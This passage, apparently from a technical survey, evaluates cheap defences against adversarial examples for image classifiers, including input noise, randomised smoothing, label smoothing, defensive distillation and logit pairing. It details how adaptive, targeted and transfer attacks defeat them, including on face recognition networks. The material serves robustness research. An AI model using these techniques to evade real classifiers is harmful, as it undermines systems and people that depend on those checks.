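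They tested 12 settings on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with an attack budget of 8/255 and 40 steps: JPEG at three quality levels, three bit depths, Gaussian noise at three strengths, a median filter, random resizing and padding, and bit-depth reduction combined with a median filter. Without an attack or a filter, the device sent 46.3 per cent of the images to the cloud. The unaware attack raised this to between 91 and 93 per cent with random resizing, and to 85.6 per cent with the most effective setting, JPEG at quality 50. The adaptive attack, which used EOT with eight draws per step for the random settings and BPDA for the others, raised it to at least 99.8 per cent in every setting. The strongest settings lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points.

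Lowering confidence is an easy goal. On the unfiltered classifier, a budget of 0.5/255 was enough for nearly every image, and the attack was allowed 16 times that. The test is good evidence that low-compute preprocessing does not stop an adaptive optimiser, but its success rates cannot be used to estimate how often an attack would reach a chosen target class.

### Small noise against query attacks

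Noise does more against an attacker who has to estimate the gradient from queries. The NES method of Ilyas and colleagues compares the target's score at $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$, where $u$ is a random direction and σ is typically 0.001, or about a quarter of a brightness step. If the operator adds fresh noise with standard deviation ν to each query, and the score is roughly linear over such small distances, the attacker needs about

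$$1 + \frac{\nu^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

times as many queries for an equally good estimate. For noise of one brightness step, the factor is 8.7. An attack that took 15,000 queries would then take about 130,000. The same noise hardly affects a finished adversarial image, as calculated above, or a clean one.

The attacker can respond by making larger trial changes. At a σ of 0.01, the factor falls to 1.08 if the score is still close to linear over that distance. When a system returns only labels, noise makes its answers unreliable near the boundary, where the attacker has to search. If each answer is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 101 repeated queries is right about 98 per cent of the time. Noise therefore works best alongside a limit on queries.

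*Beware the Black-Box* cites a claim that randomisation is the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. Gao, whose slides call stochastic preprocessing "not promising", acknowledges that it makes black-box attacks harder. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that randomisation works against black-box attacks but fails against white-box ones. However, a query attacker whose images do reach the target class needs only one such image, so the benefit of randomisation is that it makes that image harder to find.

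### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the input, but does so to certify a decision. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, outputs the most frequent class, and uses the vote shares to prove that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change the result. Gao and colleagues therefore treat it separately from stochastic preprocessing.

The proof rests on the fact that moving the image by a distance $d$ can change any class's vote share only so much. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, a share of $p$ can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$ and rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the leading class has a share $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the leader is safe within the radius

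$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With σ at 0.25 and vote shares of 90 and 10 per cent, $R$ is 0.32. By the same argument, replacing $p_B$ with a target class's share gives a separate radius for that class. A target with 0.1 per cent of the votes cannot become the top class within a distance of 0.55, so the guarantee against misclassification as a chosen class can be considerably stronger than the guarantee against any error.

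The guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who uses EOT. It covers only small changes, whereas a change of 8/255 throughout a 224-by-224 image has an L2 length of 12.2. Noise with a σ of 0.25 amounts to 64 brightness steps, 32 times the strongest noise in the GateDrain test, so the network needs training on very noisy images. Estimating the vote shares well enough for a proof can take thousands of forward passes per image, while adding noise at test time without a proof takes one.

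## Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes how an operator trains the classifier and leaves the image alone. The usual training label for a cat photograph gives "cat" a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0. Label smoothing takes a share α of the probability, the smoothing factor, and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $y$ is the true class, class $k$ receives

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

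With ten classes and α = 0.1, the training label for a cat image assigns 0.91 to "cat" and 0.01 to each other class. Label smoothing adds almost no computation to training and none to classification. Many developers use it even when they aren't defending against attacks, because it discourages overconfident predictions and often improves accuracy on clean images.

### The margin at which the loss is least

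The cross-entropy for a smoothed label is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, and its gradient with respect to the logits is $p - q$, by the same steps as for an ordinary label. The loss is therefore least when the network's probabilities equal the smoothed label. Since a margin is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the best margin of the true class over any wrong class is

$$m = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}$$

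Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same point by writing the loss in terms of the margins $M_i = z_y - z_i$:

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\neq y} M_i$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margins grow, while the second term rises with every margin. With ten classes, α at 0.1 and all margins at 2, a small increase in one margin lowers the first term about six times as fast as it raises the second. With all margins at 6, the same increase raises the second term about four times as fast as it lowers the first. The two rates are equal when all margins are 4.51.

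| Smoothing factor | Label of the true class (10 classes) | Best margin, 10 classes | Measured range of logits | Best margin, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.51 | 5.05 | 9.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 3.19 | 3.40 | 7.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 6.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 4.72 |

The fourth column gives the distance between the lowest and highest logits that Fu and colleagues observed in trained networks. These distances closely match the formula for ten classes. The same smoothing factor has a much weaker effect when there are more classes. For example, a network with 1,000 classes and α at 0.9 should have slightly larger margins than a network with ten classes and α at 0.1.

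In some papers, label smoothing spreads the removed probability over only the wrong classes, so the true class keeps exactly 1 − α. With ten classes, a smoothing factor of 0.75 in that convention corresponds to 0.83 in the one used here.

### Why smaller logits protect nothing

Shrinking all of a network's logits by the same factor does not move any decision boundary, although a common explanation for the apparent robustness of smoothed networks is that smoothing shrinks the logits and makes the network less confident. If the logits for cat, dog and ostrich fall from 5, 3 and 0 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the output is still "cat". Every altered image that made the original network output "ostrich" still does so after scaling.

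Dividing the logits by ten does not hinder a sign-based attack on the margin either. The margin's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size at every pixel but keeps its sign, so the attack takes the same steps. If the attack uses cross-entropy instead, the gradient's direction can change, because softmax weights the other classes more equally when the logits are small. An attacker who has the network can undo this by multiplying the logits by ten before the softmax.

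Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a formula that shows what smoothing would have to do instead. If the logits are close to linear within the budget, the L-infinity change needed to move an image from its true class $y$ to class $k$ is

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

If the numerator is 10 and the denominator is 500, the attack needs a change of 0.02, or about five brightness steps. Dividing all logits by ten makes the ratio 1/50, which is still 0.02. If training reduces the numerator to 1 but the denominator only to 100, the attack needs a change of 0.01, half as much as before. The network becomes harder to attack only if the slopes shrink by a larger factor than the margin.

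Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, use a version of this formula with 1 in the numerator and conclude that smaller slopes make smoothed networks more robust. Under that version, dividing all logits by ten would make any network ten times as robust, which cannot be right because the decision boundaries would not move. A real gain from label smoothing requires decision boundaries farther from the images. If the boundaries are no farther away, the attack failed because the gradients were misleading or because its settings did not suit the smaller logits.

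### The case for smoothing

Shafahi and colleagues credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow with first observing, in 2016, that label smoothing could improve robustness. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow proposed it as a replacement for defensive distillation that takes less computation. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces the margins of the true class, but reduces the slopes in the denominator much more. They therefore asked whether a training method that reduces the margins directly would also reduce the slopes, without having to generate attacked images.

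With smoothing alone on MNIST, the smaller margins completely offset the smaller slopes, and robustness fell slightly. Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images as well changed the results. The table shows accuracy under untargeted attacks with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. The noise levels use the same scale, and the transferred images came from an ordinary network.

| Training on MNIST | Accuracy under 40-step PGD, % | Accuracy on transferred PGD images, % |
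|---|---|---|
| Smoothing 0.2 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| Smoothing 0.75 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Noise 0.5 | 11.2 | 89.4 |
| Smoothing 0.2 and noise 0.5 | 76.8 | 89.5 |
| Adversarial training | 93.2 | 96.8 |

Noise alone accounts for nearly all the resistance to transferred images. Smoothing adds protection only against the white-box attack, which misleading gradients would weaken. The gain may therefore come from a weaker attack rather than a more robust classifier, and it needs to be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

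On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, whether label smoothing or adversarial training gives higher accuracy under attack depends on the attack's loss function. Under PGD with cross-entropy, a label-smoothed network trained with α at 0.95 and noise of 30 brightness steps kept 53.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 45.8 per cent for an adversarially trained network. With the margin loss, the figures were 40.7 and 46.9 per cent. The smoothed network therefore classifies at most 40.7 per cent of images correctly under both attacks. It had higher clean accuracy, at 90.7 per cent against 87.3, and was trained without attacked images.

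Goibert and Dohmatob argue that label smoothing moves the decision boundaries themselves. A smoothed loss penalises very confident predictions as well as bad mistakes, so in their view training should place the boundary in a region with few images, about midway between two classes. They illustrate this with a linear two-class classifier whose inputs are ten or more normally distributed features. In the ten-feature version, the means range from 1 down to 0.01, and the most accurate classifier on clean data weights all features equally. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse any feature whose mean is below 0.1, so the most robust classifier ignores those features and gives the strongest one the most weight. Smoothing did move the boundary in this small example, and classifiers trained with a variant of it did better under attack than the equal-weight classifier, at a similar clean accuracy.

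Goibert and Dohmatob also tested image classifiers, but only against untargeted attacks. They report that smoothing always improved on ordinary training, though the evidence from these tests is weaker. Their best result for a small CIFAR-10 network was 16 per cent accuracy against the one-step attack with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps), compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They also acknowledge that they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for too few iterations on two of the larger set-ups, and that more would have broken those networks.

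### From 75 to 0.15 per cent accuracy

Fu and colleagues applied much stronger tests to label smoothing without noise. They trained a WideResNet, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with α set to 0.9, the value that looked best in a preliminary test with PGD. All the attacks in the table are untargeted and have a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy of the smoothed network, % | Accuracy of an adversarially trained network, % |
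|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| One-step gradient sign | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| PGD with margin loss, 20 steps | 74.1 | 50.7 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| Output-diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15 | 49.1 |
| PGD images from an ordinary network | 8.2 | 85.2 |

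The paper labels the Auto-PGD row "AA", but Auto-PGD is only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The method with output-diversified starts first moves the image to change the logits in a random direction, then begins the attack from there.

All of these attacks stay within the same budget, so the strongest one shows that the smoothed network's accuracy under attack is at most 0.15 per cent. The 74.8 per cent under 20-step PGD results from gradient masking, which is evident even from the weaker attacks. Twenty small steps left the smoothed network more accurate than ten steps of twice the size, or even a single step, although taking more steps should not make an attack weaker. Images built on another network reduced accuracy to 8.2 per cent, and an attack with full access to the weights should have done at least as well.

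The adversarially trained network stayed between 49 and 57 per cent accurate under every direct attack. That consistency is stronger evidence of robustness than a high score against one attack.

The starting point matters for the smoothed network in other attacks too. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack with an L2 limit of 140/255, its accuracy was 37.8 per cent when the attack started from the original image and 8.5 per cent when it started from a black one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy changed by only one percentage point. Fu and colleagues kept the constant $c$ fixed at 0.1 in these runs. Smaller logits make the classification loss smaller relative to the distance term, so a fixed $c$ can make a smoothed network look harder to attack than it is. Carlini and Wagner's original attack searches over $c$, which corrects for this.

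In Fu and colleagues' tests, the false protection against PGD became substantial only when α exceeded 0.3, and it peaked at 0.9. Ordinary training recipes use about 0.1, so a network that already uses label smoothing to improve clean accuracy is unlikely to resist even a standard iterative attack.

Fu and colleagues still recommend smoothing where a low level of defence is needed quickly and with few resources. Their transfer result weakens this advice, because attacks built on an ordinary network are nearly as effective against a smoothed network as attacks built on the smoothed network itself.

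### How a gradient can point away from the target

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for such failures and name label smoothing as one of the main causes. A margin is the difference between two logits, so its gradient has two parts. If these point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one would lead to a misclassification.

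They explain this with an image consisting of a single number. In the following version, with example values added, the attacker can shift the number by up to 2 in either direction and wants the logit of class B to exceed that of the true class, A.

| Shift | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 0 (original image) | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| +2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

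Suppose that near the original image, moving one unit to the right lowers A's logit by 1 and B's by 0.5. B then gains 0.5 relative to A, so the attack moves right and ends at +2, where the classifier still outputs A. An attack that only raised B's logit would move left and succeed at −2, although A's logit is slightly higher there than at the start.

Ma and colleagues found that raising only the highest wrong logit worked better than attacking the full margin between it and the correct class's logit on four adversarially trained defences with strongly imbalanced gradients. It worked less well on a standard adversarially trained network without this imbalance. They therefore built an attack that first targets one of the two logits, alternating between them at each restart, and then switches to the full margin. They tested it on 17 defences based on adversarial training. On six of them, it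 reduced accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best earlier single attack did.

Their attack is untargeted, but the same idea carries over to a target class $t$. At step $k$ of restart $r$, the attacker could increase

$$\ell = \begin{cases} z_t & k < K',\ r \text{ even}\\ -\max_{i\neq t} z_i & k < K',\ r \text{ odd}\\ z_t - \max_{i\neq t} z_i & k \ge K' \end{cases}$$

where $K'$ is the step at which the second stage begins. The first line is the logit loss that works well for transfer. By itself it can leave another class ahead of the target, which is why the attack ends with the full margin.

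Fu and colleagues object that imbalance is too sweeping an explanation and that Ma and colleagues do not say how smoothing would cause it. They argue more generally that the attack gets stuck in a poor local solution, and that large steps and varied starting points help it escape. They do not claim to know why smoothing creates these local solutions. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that one run of PGD from near the original image is a poor test of a smoothed network.

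### Target success on smoothed networks

All the attacks described so far in this section are untargeted. There are few direct measurements of how often attacks reach their target class on smoothed networks. The most useful ones come from *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), which mainly studies attacks that reconstruct training images from a trained network. The paper also tested evasion attacks on face recognition networks, with a budget of 8/255 and a random target class for each image. The ten-step attack used PGD with steps of 2/255.

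| Target success, % | One step, no smoothing | One step, α = 0.1 | Ten steps, no smoothing | Ten steps, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 55.6 | 7.8 | 99.95 | 92.4 |
| FaceScrub, ResNeXt-50 | 52.5 | 6.8 | 100 | 83.6 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 100 | 93.1 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 31.6 | 17.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| CelebA, ResNeXt-50 | 28.6 | 11.7 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 99.9 | 98.0 |

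Smoothing at the usual strength sharply reduced the success of the one-step attack, which is a poor targeted attack anyway. With ten steps, the attack reached the target for 94 per cent of images on average. It used no restarts and no loss adapted to smoothing, so it may have failed on the other 6 per cent only because it needed more time. The untargeted version succeeded on every image on all six smoothed networks, so the networks had no general resistance to small changes.

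The study does not report how often images from failed targeted attacks returned to their true class. Its figures also include images that the networks misclassified before any attack, which affects the results for an attack that changes a single pixel. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, that attack's untargeted success fell from 7.6 per cent without smoothing to 3.9 per cent with it. Most of that drop came from better accuracy on clean images, where the error rate fell from 5.1 to 2.6 per cent.

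The same experiment contains an unusually clear case of masking. The researchers also trained networks with a negative smoothing factor of −0.05, which sets the label of the true class slightly above 1 and the other labels slightly below 0. The formula for the best margin then has no solution, and training increases the margins without limit. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, untargeted PGD succeeded on only 13.9 per cent of images, while targeted PGD succeeded on 98.5 per cent. Every successful targeted attack also causes an error, so an untargeted attacker could have succeeded on at least about 98.5 per cent of images. Targeted PGD had the higher success rate on five of the six networks. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* nevertheless concludes that negative smoothing makes networks more robust.

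The likely cause is that when a network is confident and correct, the untargeted cross-entropy gradient becomes very small, while the targeted gradient is close to its maximum. On an extremely confident network, the untargeted gradient is so small that rounding errors can distort or erase it. A tester who ran only untargeted PGD would have missed the weakness, which targeted PGD exposed with the same optimiser.

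An operator who adopts ordinary smoothing to defend a face recognition model against evasion may also make it easier to recover the faces in the training data. In one of the study's reconstruction attacks on a CelebA network, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the success rate from 43.6 to 68.9 per cent. Most of the other reconstruction attacks also became more successful.

### What smoothing does to the choice of target

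A smoothed label assigns the same small probability to every wrong class. For a photograph of a tabby cat, another breed of cat gets the same probability as a container ship. Fu and colleagues' ideal solution therefore has the same margin for every wrong class. An ordinary label also gives every wrong class the same probability, zero, but the ordinary loss has no finite minimum that would fix the margins, so the network can leave the other breed far closer to the true class than the ship is.

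In the ideal solution, smoothing makes the margins equal on the clean image, so an attacker can no longer use the scores there to tell which target is closer. Some targets are still easier to reach, because their margins close faster as the image changes. Real networks only approximate the ideal solution, so their scores may still partly show which targets are closer, especially when smoothing is mild.

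Label smoothing can bias experiments that choose the target class by its score. On an ordinary network, the runner-up is usually an easy target and the least likely class a hard one. On a heavily smoothed network, the wrong classes have nearly equal scores, so both targets may be little different from random ones. Attacking the runner-up on both networks could therefore make smoothing look protective, because it compares an easy target on the ordinary network with an average one on the smoothed network. Attacking the least likely class could make smoothing look harmful. Using random targets, or every wrong class in turn, avoids this bias.

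An attacker who can target any wrong class can estimate which is easiest to reach by dividing each class's margin by the size of the margin's gradient, as DeepFool does, and choosing the class with the smallest result. This takes about one gradient computation per class. The estimate may be wrong on a network trained with heavy label smoothing, because gradients near the original image can be misleading. The attacker could instead rank the classes on a network trained without label smoothing, provided that the two networks have similar decision boundaries.

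Goibert and Dohmatob propose variants that treat the wrong classes differently from one another. Their second-best smoothing gives the whole share α to the runner-up. With α at 0.1, the true class has a label of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2 between them. The label does not limit the true class's margin over the other classes. Their adversarial smoothing gives the share to the lowest-scoring class instead. They found only small differences between the variants, but they tested only untargeted attacks. The choice could matter more against targeted attacks, because each variant limits the true class's margin over a different class.

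### Smoothing within adversarial training

Adversarial training can also use smoothed labels for its attacked images. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under untargeted attacks.

| Smoothing factor | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | WideResNet: clean | WideResNet: PGD | WideResNet: AutoAttack |
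|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| 0.1 | 82.7 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 86.0 | 56.9 | 52.7 |
| 0.2 | 82.7 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 86.1 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| 0.3 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 86.0 | 57.6 | 52.7 |
| 0.4 | 82.4 | 54.1 | 48.8 | 86.2 | 57.6 | 52.7 |

Moderate smoothing improved accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 0.8 points and barely affected clean accuracy. This gain is much more credible than one measured with PGD alone, because AutoAttack combines different losses and includes an attack that uses no gradients, but it is small. For comparison, gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training changed the ResNet-18 result by up to 0.4 points, an effect Pang and colleagues call marginal. Slightly changing weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, could change robust accuracy by more than seven points.

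On the WideResNet, accuracy under PGD kept rising up to a smoothing factor of 0.4, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 0.2. The difference is small but consistent with stronger smoothing beginning to mislead PGD.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, deliberately produced a much larger difference. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by random noise and then one gradient sign step. The noise could be up to six times the budget of 8/255, but they then clipped the total change to that budget. Without smoothing, the network had zero accuracy under 20-step PGD. Increasing the smoothing factor to 0.75, counted over the wrong classes only, raised accuracy under the same attack to about 75 per cent. They attribute the rise to masking.

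The noise probably explains why training without smoothing failed completely. If the gradient step is as large as the budget, about two thirds of the pixel values end up at the edge of the budget whichever way that step goes. Most of the change in each training image is therefore random rather than adversarial. The recipe then resembles Shafahi and colleagues' combination of noise and smoothing, which is another reason to doubt that the robustness they measured with PGD is all real.

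Smoothing had a much smaller effect on PGD when Naseer and colleagues generated the training images with ten attack steps instead of one, so smoothing is most misleading when the training attack is weak. They argue that feature scattering and adversarial mixup, two published defences with high reported robustness, benefit from the same kind of masking because both use strong smoothing.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiment. They claim that a smoothed label always produces a weaker training gradient than an ordinary one. Smoothing does weaken the gradient early in training, when the network is unsure, but can strengthen it later. For example, if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that class has a size of 0.01 with an ordinary label and 0.08 with a smoothed label of 0.91.

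Even moderate label smoothing does not always help adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested smoothing on additional images labelled by a classifier, to reduce the harm from wrong labels, and left the labels of the original CIFAR-10 images unsmoothed. Robust accuracy fell, and the results varied without a clear relation to the smoothing factor.

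### Transfer to and from smoothed networks

The heavily smoothed network classified only 8.2 per cent of PGD images from an ordinary network correctly, so heavy smoothing hardly protects against untargeted transfer. Its accuracy was 9.2 per cent on images built with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 50.3 per cent on one-step images. Fu and colleagues compared the smoothed network only with adversarially trained ones, so it is unclear whether smoothing reduced transfer at all. The right comparison would have been a second network trained without smoothing from a different random start. A targeted test needs the same control, because images transferred between ordinary networks also often fail to produce the attacker's chosen class.

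Shafahi and colleagues report better transfer results for networks trained with both smoothing and noise. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks was 71.6 per cent accurate on transferred PGD images, compared with 63.4 per cent for an adversarially trained network. They built the images on an adversarially trained surrogate network and took the comparison figure from an earlier paper. Awad and colleagues found that images built on such networks transfer especially well to other adversarially trained networks, so part of the eight-point difference may come from the choice of surrogate.

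An attacker with full access to the network can use transfer to get past misleading gradients. Naseer and colleagues' attack takes its direction partly from a surrogate whose gradients are not masked, such as an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. One part of the loss rewards changes that match the adversarial direction on the surrogate, and another rescales the logits of the network under attack. The attack still optimises against the smoothed network, so it does not have to rely on directions that work only on the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues report results comparable to AutoAttack's with much less computation.

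If the attacker smooths the surrogate instead, this could help or hurt targeted transfer. On an ordinary surrogate, a cross-entropy attack may push down mainly one or two classes that another network does not confuse with the target. Smoothing spreads the probability more evenly, so the attack depends less on which classes compete with the target on that surrogate. This could help transfer for the same reason the plain logit loss does.

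Heavy smoothing could also harm transfer. If a simple attack gets stuck on the surrogate, it produces no successful image to transfer, and a direction that results from masking is unlikely to work on other networks. An attacker using a smoothed surrogate should start with a small α and confirm that the attack reaches the target on the surrogate.

Standard Inception v3 weights may well come from training with label smoothing, which Fu and colleagues trace to work on the Inception architecture. Inception v3 was also the poorest surrogate for targeted transfer in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This hints that smoothing makes a surrogate worse, but Inception v3's architecture also differs from that of the better surrogates, so smoothing may have nothing to do with the result. Measuring the effect of smoothing would require training the same architecture with several smoothing factors and running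 the attack on each model with the same images and targets.

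## Other cheap changes to outputs, and rejecting suspicious inputs

Unlike label smoothing, which keeps a network's logits small, defensive distillation makes them very large, and for a time it appeared to stop almost every known attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) found in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that distillation shrank the gradients used in attacks by a factor of $10^{30}$, and they attributed the steep fall in attack success to these smaller gradients.

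### Defensive distillation

The method uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The operator trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. The second network runs at temperature 1 when deployed.

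Because the softmax divides the logits by $T$ during training, the network learns to produce logits about $T$ times as large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$. At temperature 1, the softmax uses these larger logits without scaling them down.

If the logits for cat, dog and ostrich change from 5, 3 and 0 to 500, 300 and 0, the probability of "dog" falls to about $10^{-87}$. That is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. The table shows the gradient that remains for an attacker targeting "ostrich".

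| Loss | Gradient with respect to the logits (cat, dog, ostrich) |
|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 0, 0, 0 |
| Target probability, without a logarithm | 0, 0, 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, computed stably | 1, 0, −1 |
| Margin loss | 1, 0, −1 |

The targeted cross-entropy keeps its full gradient only if the program computes the loss from the logits, as $\log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_t$, which gives 500 here. If the program computes the probability first, it gets 0, whose logarithm is infinite, and the gradient becomes undefined or zero. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS failed on distilled networks for this kind of reason, and that it worked again when they divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax.

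Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the same idea in the first break of defensive distillation, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the softmax inputs and made two other small changes to a standard attack, which then reached the target on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images by changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. Their later attacks, which use the margin loss, reached every target.

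Those attacks look for the smallest successful change, so distance is a better measure of the defence than success rate. For random targets, distillation increased the average distance by 13 to 25 per cent on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it increased the L2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60 and the L-infinity distance from 0.013 to 0.023. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which understates the CIFAR-10 result, but 0.023 is still well within a budget of 8/255. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the success rate of an earlier attack from 91 to 0.5 per cent, but in their MNIST tests the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance their L2 attack needed.

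### A simple targeted attack is enough

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) found that it stopped only the untargeted version. They trained a network to distinguish two MNIST digits and distilled it at a temperature of 30, and targeted sign attacks still worked, even with a single step. They support this with plots of the logits but give no success rates.

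With only two classes, this difference can come only from rounding. Both attacks raise the wrong logit and lower the true one, with a gradient of size $1-p$ in the untargeted case and $p$ in the targeted case, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. In exact arithmetic, a sign step would give the same image in both attacks. Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation can completely protect against untargeted attacks, but an attacker who wants any error can run the targeted attack.

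The two-class result may not carry over fully to ten classes, where a third class can get the highest score. Carlini and Wagner report that the one-step attack still failed on their distilled networks after they divided the logits by $T$, and say they cannot explain why. One-step targeted attacks are weak even without distillation.

JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, also fails on distilled networks despite being targeted. Katzir and Elovici attribute this to the vanishing gradient in the part of the attack that lowers the true class's score. But when JSMA uses probabilities, the gradient of the target's probability vanishes too. The version that uses logits fails because it adds up the changes in all the other logits, and distillation magnifies the irrelevant ones.

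Katzir and Elovici also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network unable to learn, because attacks and learning rely on the same gradients. This does not follow, because a strong gradient in the logits shows the attacker which direction to change the image in, but not how large the change must be. A network can keep that gradient and still require a larger change, which is what adversarial training aims for.

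They also found that training one network at a high temperature and deploying it at temperature 1 worked as well as the full procedure on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that the protection came from the larger logits, not from what the second network learned from the first.

### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

Two years after distillation failed, researchers reported similar gains from making logits smaller. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. For each pair $x$ and $x'$, they added a penalty to the training loss:

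$$\lambda\,L\big(z(x),\,z(x')\big)$$

where $L$ measures the difference between the two sets of logits and λ sets its weight. In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$, so the method takes about as much computation as adversarial training. In clean logit pairing, $x$ and $x'$ are two random training images, usually from different classes. The network can reduce this penalty by making all its logits smaller. Logit squeezing does the same more directly by penalising the size of the logits. The last two methods add almost no computation, though they worked best with random noise added to the training images.

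On MNIST, squeezing kept 86.4 per cent accuracy under untargeted PGD, compared with 93.2 per cent for adversarial training. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing against targeted attacks of at most ten steps, with a budget of 16/255. With this defence, Inception v3 kept 27.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.9 per cent for their version of adversarial training. On ResNet-101, accuracy was 30.2 per cent with adversarial logit pairing and 1.6 per cent with label smoothing.

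*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports running PGD on the released ImageNet model for up to 1,000 steps. With the same budget and random targets, the attack produced the target class on 98.6 per cent of images, and the model classified only 0.6 per cent correctly. Raising the step count from 20 to 100 in the developers' test code had already lowered accuracy considerably. The developers accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the test does not directly refute the 27.9 per cent figure.

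In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also tested the versions that need little compute, which they had to train themselves. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, under PGD with random targets and a budget of 16/255.

| Accuracy, % | No attack | 10 steps | 400 larger steps | 400 larger steps, 100 restarts |
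|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clean logit pairing | 48.5 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, released model | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial training | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

The lightweight methods tripled accuracy under the ten-step attack, but the strongest attack removed nearly all of that gain. Pairing raised adversarial training's accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and reduced its clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The table doesn't show how often the attacks produced the target class, so some of the errors may be predictions of other wrong classes.

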